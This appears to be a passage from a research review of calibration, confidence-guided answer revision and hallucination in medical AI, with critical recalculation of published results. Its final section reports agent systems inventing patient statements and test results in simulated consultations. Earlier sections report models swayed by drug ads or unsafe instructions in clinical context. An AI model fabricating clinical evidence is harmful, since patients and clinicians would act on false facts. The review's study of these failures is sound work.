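### Deciding whether to revise at all

Zhang's study also tested whether signals from the first answer can predict when revising it will help. A small classifier, called a gate, used features such as the answer's confidence and format to determine whether to request a revision.

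| Model and questions | First answer | Always revise | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

BoolQ contains yes-or-no reading questions, and Corr2Cause tests reasoning about cause and effect. The gate was almost irrelevant in the first case, very useful in the second and harmful in the third, where it blocked all of the gain. Always revising Llama's answers fixed 381 errors and spoiled 44 right answers, about a fifth of those it had right. If the gated results had been compared only with the first answer, the gate would have seemed responsible for an improvement that came almost entirely from revision. Zhang also warns that some gate results lack records proving that the training and test questions were separate. The gate combined confidence with other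 features, so its results don't isolate the effect of confidence.

*CoRefine* (2026) bases a similar decision on how token probabilities change over a whole chain of reasoning. In its tests, confidence distinguished right from wrong solutions mainly in the last 30% of the text and was misleading early on. A gate based only on the start of a solution would miss this difference.

### Checking without a confidence score

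*HalluClean* (Zhao and Zhang, 2026) revises answers without scoring confidence. A model plans how to check an answer, carries out the plan, and decides whether the answer contains a hallucination. If it does, the model rewrites the answer in a fourth call, using the reasoning from the check.

The tests of HalluClean covered question answering, dialogue, summaries, mathematics problems that can't be solved as written, and pairs of contradictory texts. On question answering with GPT-3.5 Turbo, it reduced hallucinations by 72.5%, according to a GPT-4o mini judge. Only 25.5% of the 200 hallucinated answers became close enough to the reference answer in wording and meaning to count as acceptable. The similarity test may reject some good rewrites, but many revisions probably removed a false claim without supplying the right one.

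The 72.5% also doesn't cover correct answers. The question-answering test of detection used 200 hallucinated and 200 correct answers, so we can calculate the number of false alarms from the reported accuracy and F1 score (which combines the share of flagged answers that are wrong with the share of wrong answers that are flagged).

| Question answering | Wrong answers flagged, of 200 | Right answers flagged, of 200 |
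|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, asked directly | 41 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, HalluClean | 141 | 75 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, HalluClean with background knowledge | 146 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3, asked directly | 98 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3, HalluClean | 148 | 66 |

With DeepSeek-V3, HalluClean caught 50 more errors and raised 49 more false alarms, so its verdicts were hardly more accurate overall. Background knowledge helped much more, cutting GPT-3.5 Turbo's false alarms from 75 to 17.

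False alarms matter more when most answers are right, as they usually are in practice. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong. At GPT-3.5 Turbo's rates without background knowledge, HalluClean would produce about 26 acceptable corrections and send about 338 right answers for revision. If revision made more than about one in thirteen of those right answers wrong, accuracy would fall. Zhao and Zhang don't measure how often this happens. *FactCorrector* (2026) includes a test of this kind, which runs its correction method on answers already known to be true and checks whether they keep their meaning. It also found that corrections sometimes contained many more claims than the original answers, which creates more chances for new errors.

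### Checking single claims about images

*Taming Object Hallucinations with Verified Atomic Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) introduces TACO, which applies sampling agreement to descriptions of images. A separate language model, Claude 3 Sonnet or 3.7 Sonnet, turns each claim in a description into a yes-or-no question such as "Is there a truck?" and paraphrases it nine times. The image model answers every version. TACO takes the majority answer and measures confidence as the share of answers that agree, or as that share weighted by token probability. Claude then rewrites the description to match, without seeing the image.

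On AMBER, a set of 1,004 image-description tasks, the weighted version of TACO reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5 7B's descriptions with a hallucination from 49.5% to 28.8%. Coverage, the share of the objects in a picture that a description mentions, also fell, from 51.1% to 49.0%. For CogVLM2, hallucinations fell from 50.9% to 37.1% and coverage from 61.9% to 59.0%. The lower coverage suggests that TACO removed a few true claims along with many false ones.

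On other tests, TACO sometimes made CogVLM2 worse. Its accuracy on POPE, which asks whether an object is in a picture, fell from 88.5% to 87.4% when the absent objects were chosen at random. Its average quality score on MM-Hal, a set of 96 open-ended questions, fell from 2.71 to 2.59, although hallucinations became slightly rarer. TACO also overcorrected the model's tendency to answer "yes". On HallusionBench, a set of difficult image questions, CogVLM2 said "yes" 17 percentage points too often without TACO and 7 or 8 points too rarely with it.

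The confidence score seems to matter little. Weighting the votes by token probability gave nearly the same results on AMBER as counting them, and TACO acts on the majority answer however narrow the majority is. Even without the paraphrases, TACO raised CogVLM2's accuracy on HallusionBench from 53.1% to 60.7%, compared with 63.9% for the full method. Liu and colleagues say that TACO improves calibration but report neither ECE nor Brier scores. They do show that answers to paraphrases disagreed more when the majority was wrong.

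This method needs 12 calls to Claude and 90 to the image model for a description with ten claims, about as many as the repeated prompts with 17 judges discussed earlier.

### When a wrong claim scores high

Revision guided by confidence works only if wrong claims tend to score lower than right ones. With a threshold of 0.7, C2R returns a wrong first answer that scores 0.9 without revising it. ConFix uses a wrong claim with a high score as a reference, and TACO keeps it if the model confirms it under most paraphrases. HalluClean doesn't use a score, but its check still depends on the model's own beliefs unless the model receives outside evidence.

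A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that true facts score higher than false ones. The measure used in the ConFix paper averages confidence and correctness over each answer before comparing them. Suppose an answer contains a relevant true fact with confidence 0.2 and a relevant false one with confidence 0.8. Both averages are 0.5, so the calibration error is 0, yet ConFix would use the false fact to rewrite the true one. AUROC within each answer would be a better test of this ranking.

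For C2R, accuracy rose with the confidence of the first answer. When Jang and colleagues sorted answers into ten groups by confidence, the average correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.95. But the questions they used came without misleading documents.

None of the four methods was tested on misleading passages. C2R came closest with text because some of its sub-answers were wrong, and there confidence rose but accuracy did not. TACO's tests included HallusionBench questions that a model could answer from general knowledge, with an image that added to that knowledge or corrected it. These questions test a conflict between memory and evidence, but the model should trust the evidence in the images. False passages usually did not raise uncertainty in the models that Zhou and colleagues tested, so a method that revises only low-confidence claims would probably miss many of the resulting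 errors.

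## Better prompts and recalibrated scores on medical image questions

Researchers have tried both better prompts and recalibration on models that answer questions about medical images, such as which organ a scan shows or what disease it suggests. The image is part of the context, and a model can err by ignoring it and giving whatever answer the question's wording makes likely. Kriz, Janes and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt4Trust*, trained a small model to write extra prompts and reported much better calibration. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, found that no prompting strategy improved calibration consistently, while simple recalibration did. These results do not necessarily conflict, because the studies tested different kinds of prompt and neither tested the other's method.

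### A prompt written for each question

Prompt4Trust trains Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to read a question and its four answer options and write a short piece of advice. Qwen2-VL-2B, which accepts images as well as text, then reads the image, the question and the advice, and gives an answer with a confidence out of 100. The answering model's parameters stay fixed during training.

In one example, the model had to say what pattern the atrophy (loss of tissue) in a brain scan suggests. Without advice, it chose multiple sclerosis with 90% confidence. When advised to look for unusual patterns and consider the diagnostic criteria for each option, it chose Alzheimer's disease, the right answer, with 80% confidence. Its explanation was still poor, since it described the brain's size and shape as normal.

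During training, the small model writes eight versions of the advice for each question, and the answering model tries them all. Training makes the versions that earned more than the others more likely. If the model reports confidence p, the reward is

ln p for a right answer, and ln(1 − p) − 1 for a wrong one

A reply that the software can't read earns about −27.6. Kriz and colleagues say that the extra −1 discourages overconfidence, and that some right answers may get lower confidence because of it. The algebra doesn't support this. If an answer has a probability a of being right, the expected reward is

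a ln p + (1 − a) ln(1 − p) − (1 − a)

The first two terms are the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, which is a proper score, and the last term doesn't contain p. The best confidence to report is therefore a, with or without the extra −1.

The extra −1 encourages accuracy more than caution, because it changes how the reward depends on accuracy. Under the logarithmic score alone, a model whose stated confidence matches its accuracy gets the same average reward at 10% accuracy as at 90%, and the lowest at 50%. Advice that raised accuracy from 25%, the rate for random guessing, to 40% would therefore lower the reward. The extra −1 moves the low point from 50% to 27%, so almost any improvement on random guessing raises the reward.

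The small model is not given the image, so its advice can reflect that some types of question tend to be hard, but not that a particular scan is blurred.

### What the learned prompts gained

Kriz and colleagues used PMC-VQA, a set of 227,000 multiple-choice questions about mostly radiological images from academic papers. They trained on 5,000 questions, tuned the settings on another 1,000 and tested on 2,000. One baseline added "think step-by-step, do not be over-confident" to every question. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

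| Method | ECE | Brier score | Readable answers | Accuracy, all questions | Accuracy, readable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request for confidence | 0.517 | 0.523 | 1,803 | 40.40% | 44.8% |
| Fixed advice | 0.493 | 0.496 | 1,923 | 44.25% | 46.0% |
| Agreement among 21 samples | 0.265 | 0.323 | 1,866 | 36.60% | 39.2% |
| Prompt4Trust | 0.163 | 0.264 | 1,971 | 45.95% | 46.6% |

Accuracy was 5.6 points higher than with the plain request, but only 1.8 points higher among readable replies. Most of the gain came from more replies being in the right format, because Kriz and colleagues counted every unreadable reply as wrong, including any that gave an answer without a confidence score.

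Average confidence on wrong answers fell from 0.960 to 0.571. This is a large improvement, but the average wrong answer was still scored as more likely right than wrong. Together with the ECE and Brier score, this figure implies an average confidence of about 0.6 to 0.7 on right answers, which is still fairly close to the average on wrong ones.

Among answers with a confidence of at least 0.85, accuracy was 76.87% with Prompt4Trust and 44.74% with the plain request. This comparison somewhat favours Prompt4Trust, because the plain request gave nearly every answer a confidence that high, while Prompt4Trust did so only for a selected group of unstated size. Still, that group was far more accurate than Prompt4Trust's answers as a whole, so its high scores do help identify answers that are more likely to be correct. Those scores are still too high, by at least 8 points on average.

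Prompt4Trust fails the base-rate test. Its Brier score was 0.264, worse than the 0.466 × 0.534 = 0.249 it would have got by giving every readable answer a confidence of 46.6%, the share that were right. Recalibration could probably fix this. An ECE of 0.163 means the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy is at least 0.163², or about 0.027, so closing the gaps would lower the Brier score to about 0.24 or less.

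Kriz and colleagues ran no recalibration baseline, although their 1,000 validation questions would have been enough to fit one. With the plain request, right and wrong answers had almost the same very high confidence, so we estimate that Platt scaling would have turned nearly every score into about 0.45. The ECE would have been close to 0 and the Brier score about 0.247, both better than Prompt4Trust's. But scores this uniform would have been almost useless for choosing which answers to trust, whereas Prompt4Trust did identify a group of answers that was right about three quarters of the time.

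The small model's advice also improved calibration in two larger models that it had not trained with, but it made them less accurate.

| Answering model and method | ECE | Brier score | Accuracy | Accuracy at confidence of 0.85 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, plain request | 0.387 | 0.396 | 52.15% | 53.05% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Prompt4Trust | 0.289 | 0.317 | 48.65% | 74.65% |
| InternVL3-14B, plain request | 0.371 | 0.377 | 54.35% | 54.55% |
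| InternVL3-14B, Prompt4Trust | 0.302 | 0.327 | 51.17% | 63.97% |

Kriz and colleagues describe the accuracy as comparable, but with the advice each larger model answered over 60 fewer of the 2,000 questions correctly. Their Brier scores also fail the base-rate test, which has a threshold of about 0.25. Users of these models would get better confidence labels but more wrong answers. The transfer does suggest that the small model learned something about which questions are hard in general, not only about one answering model's weaknesses.

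### Eight models and eight ways of asking

The closest earlier study, *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025), covered only closed questions and models with 7 billion parameters, as Byun and colleagues point out. Byun and colleagues tested eight open models with 2 to 38 billion parameters, from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3 and LLaVA-NeXT families. They used 2,012 medical image questions from VQA-RAD, SLAKE and VQA-Med-2019, of which 670 were yes-or-no questions and 1,342 were open.

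Two of the eight ways of getting a confidence score used sampling agreement, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The other six asked the model to state its confidence:

- a plain request for a percentage
- the same request after step-by-step reasoning
- a separate question about confidence after the answer
- a warning that the model would be punished for confident errors
- a request for three guesses, each with a probability
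- a choice of phrases such as "highly likely", which the researchers converted into numbers

Every model was overconfident, with sampling agreement averaging 19 to 34 percentage points above accuracy. Larger models weren't reliably better calibrated. Accuracy rose from 56% for the smallest Qwen3-VL model to 65% for the largest, but the ECE only fell from 0.316 to 0.307. Another language model marked the open answers, and a human expert's check suggests that it understated accuracy by roughly 3 percentage points, which is too little to explain the gaps between agreement and accuracy.

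The results of asking for three guesses show why Byun and colleagues found no consistently good prompt. The figures are for verbalised confidence on open questions.

| Model | ECE, plain request | ECE, three guesses | ECE, plain request with Platt scaling | AUROC, plain request | AUROC, three guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.363 | 0.420 | 0.052 | 0.710 | 0.598 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.353 | 0.140 | 0.055 | 0.614 | 0.742 |
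| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 0.541 | 0.507 | 0.020 | 0.603 | 0.557 |
| Average | 0.419 | 0.356 | 0.042 | 0.642 | 0.632 |

Asking for three guesses improved both calibration and AUROC for InternVL3-8B but made both worse for Qwen3-VL-8B. Platt scaling lowered the ECE of all three models to below 0.06, and on yes-or-no questions it cut the average ECE from 0.243 to 0.038. Byun and colleagues fitted the scaling on some of the questions and tested it on the rest.

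As expected, Platt scaling left every AUROC unchanged. The limits of recalibration are clearest for Qwen3-VL-2B on yes-or-no questions, where ECE fell from 0.200 to a nearly perfect 0.005 but AUROC stayed at 0.559. The corrected scores therefore did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Byun and colleagues do not report Brier scores, which would show how much the corrected scores improve on giving every answer the same confidence score.

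One of the prompt results may have little to do with confidence. When InternVL3-8B answered first and rated its confidence in a second step, its ECE on open questions was 0.906. That implies an accuracy below 10%, but the same model got 54% of these questions right when the prompt asked for only the answer in a set format. The two-step prompt set no format for the answer, so the model may have written longer replies that the marking program scored as wrong.

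### Adding a signal from a changed image

Since recalibration can't reorder the scores, Byun and colleagues added a second source of information, in a method they call hallucination-aware calibration. The model answers the question ten times with the original image and ten times with a slightly altered copy that keeps the medically important content. A program contrasts the two sets of answers and computes the semantic entropy of the result. A higher value, h, suggests that the answer has weaker support in the image. The corrected confidence is

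σ(ac + bh + d)

where σ is the sigmoid function from Platt scaling, c is the original confidence, and a, b and d come from fitting the formula to marked answers. In all 160 fits, a was never negative and b was never positive, so a higher h never raised the corrected score.

For Qwen3-VL-8B's verbalised confidence on open questions, the average fitted values were a = 12.9, b = −0.79 and d = −11.3. With these values, an answer with a confidence of 0.95 gets a corrected score of 0.72 if h is 0 and 0.35 if h is 2. An answer with a confidence of 0.90 and an h of 0 gets 0.58, so it now ranks above the 0.95 answer with an h of 2.

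AUROC rose by an average of 5.3 points across all eight models, both types of question, and both sampled and verbalised confidence. The gain was 7.3 points on open questions, and 10.1 points for verbalised confidence on those questions. Calibration error was about the same as with standard recalibration. Most of the benefit appeared with 10 to 25 marked answers, and the results levelled off at 100 to 200.

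The 10.1-point gain partly reflects extra computing, because the comparison is between one verbalised score and a score based on 20 more answers. Sampling agreement also uses 20 answers, and without any correction its AUROC on open questions averages 0.702 over the eight models, compared with 0.730 for verbalised confidence with the image signal. With similar amounts of computing, the gain is about 3 points, and uncorrected sampling agreement scored higher for four of the eight models.

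The image signal did not help consistently on yes-or-no questions. Byun and colleagues got better results by replacing it with the difference between the probabilities of "yes" and "no". This raised AUROC from 0.639 to 0.789 for Qwen3-VL-8B, but the method requires token probabilities.

The image signal probably misses consistent errors too. If a model ignores the image and gives the same wrong answer all 20 times, h would presumably stay low because the answers don't vary. False passages that make a model wrong on every run cause a similar problem.

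### Whether the confidence depends on the image

A confidence score can separate right answers from wrong ones without using the image, because some questions are easier than others. To test for this, Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Confidence*, replaced each image with a real one for which the same question has a different answer, and kept the cases where the model went from right to wrong. Their measure is the share of these cases in which confidence was higher with the original image, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means the swap lowered confidence as often as it raised it.

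One version of Qwen3-VL-2B was trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate stated confidence. Its AUROC on SLAKE was 0.822, but its score on the image-swap test was only 0.533. In cases where the model gave the same answer to both images and was right for only one, the score was 0.514. Its confidence seems to have depended mostly on the question.

Xie and colleagues' own method, DualRead, leaves the model unchanged and trains small classifiers on its internal activations. One classifier uses the activations just before the answer, while the others use those after it and compare the answer with the parts of the image that have similar activations. On SLAKE, which also supplied its training examples, DualRead had an AUROC of 0.952 and scored 0.784 on the image-swap test. On six other datasets, its AUROC averaged 0.666 and its image-swap score averaged 0.624. On one of them, VQA-RAD,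 agreement among eight sampled answers had a higher AUROC than DualRead (0.765 against 0.728).

The image-swap test would be especially useful for Prompt4Trust, because its advice depends only on the text. Its high-confidence answers may be right more often because the small model identifies easy questions. That would help a clinician decide which questions to ask the model, but it wouldn't show when the model had misread a particular patient's scan.

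### How far the two studies disagree

The fixed advice in the Prompt4Trust experiment only lowered ECE from 0.517 to 0.493, which is consistent with what Byun and colleagues found for fixed prompts. They didn't test prompts that a model had learned to write, so their finding doesn't contradict the fall to 0.163 with learned prompts.

The final calibration errors are not comparable either, because the studies used different answering models and different types of question. Kriz and colleagues used only four-option questions, while Byun and colleagues used yes-or-no and open questions. ECE is the only one of these measures that both studies report, since Kriz and colleagues give no AUROC and Byun and colleagues give no Brier score. A method that assigns every answer the same confidence can still do well on ECE.

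Both methods also need questions with known answers. Prompt4Trust used 6,000 for training and tuning, while recalibration needs at most a few hundred. A hospital that could train Prompt4Trust could therefore also recalibrate its scores with almost no extra effort.

*Just how sure are you?* (Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues, 2026) partly links the studies. It uses PMC-VQA with Qwen2-VL-7B, a larger version of Prompt4Trust's answering model, and reports ECE, Brier score and AUROC together. One baseline, SteerConf, asks for an answer five times, with instructions that push the model's confidence to different levels, then combines the replies. The paper's own method trains the model to state its confidence. It shows the model some questions with a black image or with different wrong options, and rewards changes in confidence that match the changes in accuracy.

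| Method, Qwen2-VL-7B on PMC-VQA | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.504 | 0.503 | 0.517 | 48.8% |
| SteerConf | 0.199 | 0.264 | 0.692 | 48.4% |
| Trained confidence | 0.058 | 0.216 | 0.703 | 49.0% |

SteerConf shows that fixed prompts can add information when a system combines several replies. Its AUROC was nearly as high as the trained model's, but its Brier score fails the base-rate test, which has a threshold of 0.25 and which the trained model passes. SteerConf's problem seems to be mainly the scale of its scores. Recalibration corrects scale, but Senoglu and colleagues didn't try it.

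Another result shows how misleading ECE can be. On OmniMedVQA, another set of medical image questions, SteerConf with Google's MedGemma had a better ECE than the trained model (0.050 against 0.184), but a worse AUROC (0.693 against 0.926) and Brier score (0.196 against 0.111). Recalibration could lower the trained model's ECE, but it couldn't make SteerConf better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. On MedXpertQA, a much harder set where the models were right only about a fifth of the time, every method had an AUROC close to 0.5, so users could learn from recalibrated scores that most answers were wrong, but not which ones.

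Prompt changes and recalibration can be combined. A prompt can improve or worsen the answers and the ranking of the confidence scores, and recalibration can then correct the scale of those scores. Given the figures for InternVL3-8B, it seems sensible to choose the prompt for each model by accuracy and AUROC, then recalibrate.

### What a direct comparison would require

A direct test would use the same answering model, questions and marked examples for every method. It would run the plain request, the best fixed prompt and the learned prompts, each with and without Platt scaling. The learned prompts would need training for that model, since prompts borrowed from another model lowered accuracy. They also use the wording of each question, which Platt scaling does not, so a fair comparison would include a small classifier that reads the question and answer, like the BERT models that Xia and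 colleagues trained. Methods that sample many answers would need a comparison at equal compute.

The results should include accuracy over all questions, AUROC, and the Brier score next to its base-rate threshold. Researchers should compare accuracy at equal coverage, for example on the most confident 30% of each method's answers, rather than above a confidence of 0.85. Swapping the images would test whether confidence depends on the scan, and adding a false clinical note would test whether confidence falls when the text misleads the model.

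The test would also need more questions, or a count of how many answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. On 2,000 questions, Prompt4Trust was 1.7 percentage points more accurate than the fixed advice. If the errors were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 1.6 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

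## False details and missing evidence in clinical text

A patient's record may contain a false detail, or the fact a model needs may be missing or buried in pages of notes. Researchers have tested models in both situations and have mostly tried to fix the problem with prompts. They usually counted errors or bad choices and rarely measured the models' confidence.

### One invented detail in every case

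In a study published in *Communications Medicine* in August 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York ran the most direct test of whether a prompt can counter a false detail. According to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, they wrote fictional patient cases that each contained one made-up disease, symptom or test. They gave the models the cases first without guidance, then with a one-line warning that the information might be inaccurate. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it repeated or elaborated on the invented detail.

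The test used 300 cases and six models. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled By Fake Medical Info* reports that the invented details included a laboratory test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign". One answer described the non-existent Helkand disease as a rare genetic disorder that causes malabsorption and diarrhoea. Hallucination rates ranged from 50% to 82% across the models.

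The warning lowered the overall rate at which the models accepted the invented detail from 66% to 44%, according to Medical Economics (2025). Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior authors, said that it cut errors "nearly in half", but on these figures the fall is one third.

Setting the temperature to zero made little difference. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into picking each token, and at zero the software always picks the most likely one. If the models had elaborated on every case about two thirds of the time, removing the randomness should have pushed the rate towards 100%. The small change suggests that they nearly always elaborated on about two thirds of the cases and almost never on the rest, so most of these errors were probably not random slips. *Piloting Temperature-Driven Variability in Emergency Diagnostic Accuracy* (2025) notes that a low temperature may also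 favour the most probable diagnoses and overlook rarer ones.

Every case in this test contained an invented detail, so a model that doubted everything it read would have got a perfect score. The hallucination rate therefore doesn't show whether the warning also makes a model dismiss genuine symptoms or test results. If 20 of 1,000 real records contained a false detail of this sort, a fall of 22 percentage points would prevent about four errors. If the warning also made the model dismiss a genuine finding in five of the other 980 records, it would cause more errors than it prevented.

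The same uncertainty affects the results for GPT-5. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) repeated the group's tests on that model, but the hallucination rates given here come from two vendors' summaries and should be treated with some caution. Respan's *Clinical AI Hallucination* reports a rate of 65% for GPT-5 without a warning in the prompt, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. OwnYourAI reports 7.67% for GPT-5 with the warning. If both GPT-5 figures are right, the model may have recognised most of the invented terms but usually not mentioned them unless the prompt invited doubt. The warning might also have made it suspicious of anything unfamiliar, including rare but real conditions.

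A made-up disease is easier to catch than a real drug at the wrong dose, because the disease does not appear in the medical literature. A later Mount Sinai study, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, used more realistic errors. According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, leading models can repeat false medical claims in realistic hospital notes or social media health discussions. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, which seems to describe the same study, explains that the researchers took real discharge notes and inserted one false recommendation into each. A warning that works on "serum neurostatin" might be much less effective against a plausible recommendation in an otherwise accurate note.

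### Advertisements and unsafe instructions

Clinical context can sway a model even when it contains nothing false about the patient. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a test of 12 models on 33 physician-written cases. A clearly labelled drug advertisement raised the share of answers in which the models chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. The drug may have been a reasonable option in some cases, so the increase is not an error rate. But an advertisement contains no information about the patient, so it is hard to see a good clinical reason for the shift.

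The context may also include an instruction that would harm the patient. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a Mount Sinai-led test of 20 open models on 601 cases, of which 501 were variants of 50 templates and 100 came from MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records. The models chose between safe and potentially harmful actions. Short reminders to verify or escalate unsafe requests lowered the share of harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%, and 19 of the 20 models improved.

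That is a relative fall of 39%, similar to the effect of the warning about invented details. But the two tests measure different failures. A model that explains Helkand disease has treated a false detail as true, while a model that follows a dangerous order may still be able to identify the danger. The safety test comes closer to measuring possible harm, but its headline rate counts only harmful choices, so a reminder that made models escalate routine requests would appear just as successful.

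### Step-by-step reasoning in medicine

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, tested a prompt that adds "Let's think step by step" to the question and doesn't mention errors in the context. The revised version of the paper covers 11 models and seven tasks, and reports that step-by-step prompting reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons.

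The paper's first version describes the tasks, which come from a benchmark called Med-HALT. Three test reasoning:

- The model has to judge a randomly suggested answer that the question presents as correct.
- It has to notice that none of the listed options is right.
- It has to deal with a nonsensical medical question.

The other four test memory, for example by asking for the web address of a research article with a given title. Only the randomly suggested answer and the nonsensical question resemble a false detail in a patient's record. The 86.4% therefore combines errors caused by the prompt with gaps in the model's memory. It is also the share of comparisons that improved, so a small improvement counts as much as a large one.

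The scoring in the first version gave 1 point for a right answer and subtracted a quarter of a point for anything else, so random guessing among five options would score zero on average (0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0). Under this formula, an abstention also loses a quarter of a point, because it doesn't match the right answer. The scores therefore can't show whether a prompt made a model usefully cautious.

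According to the revised paper, physicians traced 64% to 72% of the remaining hallucinations to errors in causal or temporal reasoning. A model may have all the facts and still put them in the wrong order or mistake a consequence for a cause, so giving it more documents might not help.

The precision of the percentages depends on how well physicians agree about such errors. In the first version, seven annotators with medical training checked model outputs on 20 case reports from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. In one output, a timeline of a patient's illness, one annotator objected that it left out a gastric bypass six years earlier, another that it ignored the timing of two visits to the doctor, and a third that it assigned examination findings to the wrong visit. Agreement between pairs of annotators averaged 0.272 for the type of hallucination and 0.347 for the clinical risk, on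 an index from 0 (no shared labels) to 1 (identical labels). If the later audit had similar disagreements, "64% to 72%" is more precise than the labels can support.

Some of these errors are omissions. In one case report, the model's interpretation of the laboratory results left out the patient's very high lactate level, a sign that tissues lack oxygen. Warning the model that the record may contain errors wouldn't prevent such omissions, and could make them worse if the model became less likely to report alarming values.

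The positive result for step-by-step prompting doesn't conflict with Byun and colleagues' finding on medical images, because that finding concerned calibration. It is harder to reconcile with a test on hospital records, where the same kind of prompt had no reliable effect on accuracy.

### Learning from another model's mistakes

Liao, Franco and colleagues (2026) ran that test in *Med-HEAL*, where they collected a model's wrong answers about patients and reused them in prompts. Their 962 questions come from EHRNoteQA, a benchmark based on discharge summaries in MIMIC-IV. BioMistral-7B, a small model trained on medical papers, answered 63.8% correctly, leaving 348 wrong answers to collect.

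Some of the errors involve evidence that was plainly in front of the model. Asked whether a patient's haemoglobin had improved, BioMistral quoted the rise from 9.0 to 11.6 and said that it had not improved. GPT-4o, which sorted the errors, labelled 82.2% of them as incomplete reasoning and only 5.2% as fabricated sources. (It also labelled 98.0% as factual errors, so that category distinguishes very little.)

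BioMistral's accuracy fell from 74.1% with one discharge summary to 62.3% with two and 38.9% with three. Liao and colleagues conclude that the model has difficulty combining information from long records. A simpler cause may be that, for some questions, the relevant passage was missing from the model's input. BioMistral can process only about 4,000 tokens at a time, and Liao and colleagues note elsewhere that long discharge notes can use up most of that space.

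Using the collection to put contrasting examples in the prompt (a mistake, its correction and a good answer) brought little or no improvement, and it lowered accuracy for BioMistral and Qwen2.5. Two forms of step-by-step prompting, one asking for the evidence first and the other for the conclusion first, helped some models and not others.

A longer procedure did better:

1. The model answers the question.
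2. It reviews its answer and names the most serious error, or keeps the answer if it finds none.
3. The software searches the collection for the case with the most similar discharge summary.
4. The model writes a new answer of two or three sentences. Its prompt contains the error it named and an example of a good answer from the similar case.
5. The model compares the two answers and keeps the original if the new one seems to have more errors.

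The figures below are each model's best results, corrected for the automatic grader's mistakes. A p-value below 0.05 is the usual standard for statistical significance.

| Model | Plain question | Full procedure | Gain in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 48.1% | 50.4% | 2.3 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 76.9% | 85.9% | 9.0 | < 0.001 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.1% | 94.1% | 2.0 | 0.024 |
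| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.6% | 92.8% | 1.2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.3% | 98.0% | 1.7 | 0.07 |

Reporting the best results makes the gains look somewhat larger than a hospital should expect if it fixed the procedure in advance. The gains are also net, so they may hide correct answers that the revision made wrong, although the last step is meant to prevent that. The best-performing prompt shows the model a good answer and a description of the model's own error, but not the contrasting pair that the project set out to test. Most of the benefit may come from the self-review. The format may also have helped, because a grader can match a reply of two or three sentences to the reference more easily than a long one.

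### What the human audit adds

GPT-4o graded all the answers in the *Med-HEAL* tests, and three medical students checked 100 of its verdicts. The students agreed only modestly, mainly because one of them, a first-year, was much stricter. GPT-4o matched their majority verdict, which served as the standard, 94% of the time, compared with 80% to 89% for the individual students. GPT-4o's higher figure is more impressive because each student's own vote counted towards the majority.

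The audit also let Liao and colleagues correct the accuracy figures. GPT-4o accepted 83 of the 87 answers that the students considered right (95.4%) and 2 of the 13 that they considered wrong (15.4%). If its observed acceptance rate on a test is p̂, the estimated accuracy is

p = (p̂ − 0.154) / (0.954 − 0.154)

The denominator is 0.8, so the correction enlarges every gain by a quarter. DeepSeek's gain was 7.2 points before the correction and 9.0 after it. The least certain input is the 15.4% error rate, which is based on two mistakes in 13 answers. With so few answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 45%, which would put DeepSeek's corrected gain between about 8 and 14 points. The direction of the result is reliable if the grader's error rates are the same before and after revision, but its size is not well established.

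The audit figures are also inconsistent. According to the paper, the sample had 63 answers that GPT-4o had accepted and 37 that it had rejected, to match the full set, but the published table implies 85 and 15.

Checking only the verdicts can miss faulty reasons. One question concerned a fracture that the reference answer attributed to a drug spelled "phosphomax". BioMistral's answer attributed it to a fall, and both the students and GPT-4o marked that answer wrong. But GPT-4o's explanation cited a probable misspelling of Fosamax and described how doctors typically treat such fractures, without mentioning the invented fall. Reusing that explanation as a teaching example would pass on a poor account of the error.

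### Models that invent the missing evidence

A model that has to gather information can fill gaps with invented details. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (2026) looked for invented patient statements and measurement results. It tested OpenManus, a system in which a language model plans and carries out several steps, on simulated consultations built from medical exam questions. A second model, Llama 4, screened the output and tried to block the inventions. The table covers the original system and two medical versions, one of which had tools.

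| System | Inventions | Blocked | Not blocked | Consultations affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenManus | 728 | 532 | 196 | 69.6% |
| Medical version | 512 | 399 | 113 | 43.5% |
| Medical version with tools | 461 | 367 | 94 | 36.0% |

The filter caught 73% of the invented details in the original system and 80% in the version with tools. The number that got past the filter fell from 196 to 94, mostly because the version with tools produced fewer invented details. It produced 461, and about 124 of those would have got through if the filter had still caught only 73%.

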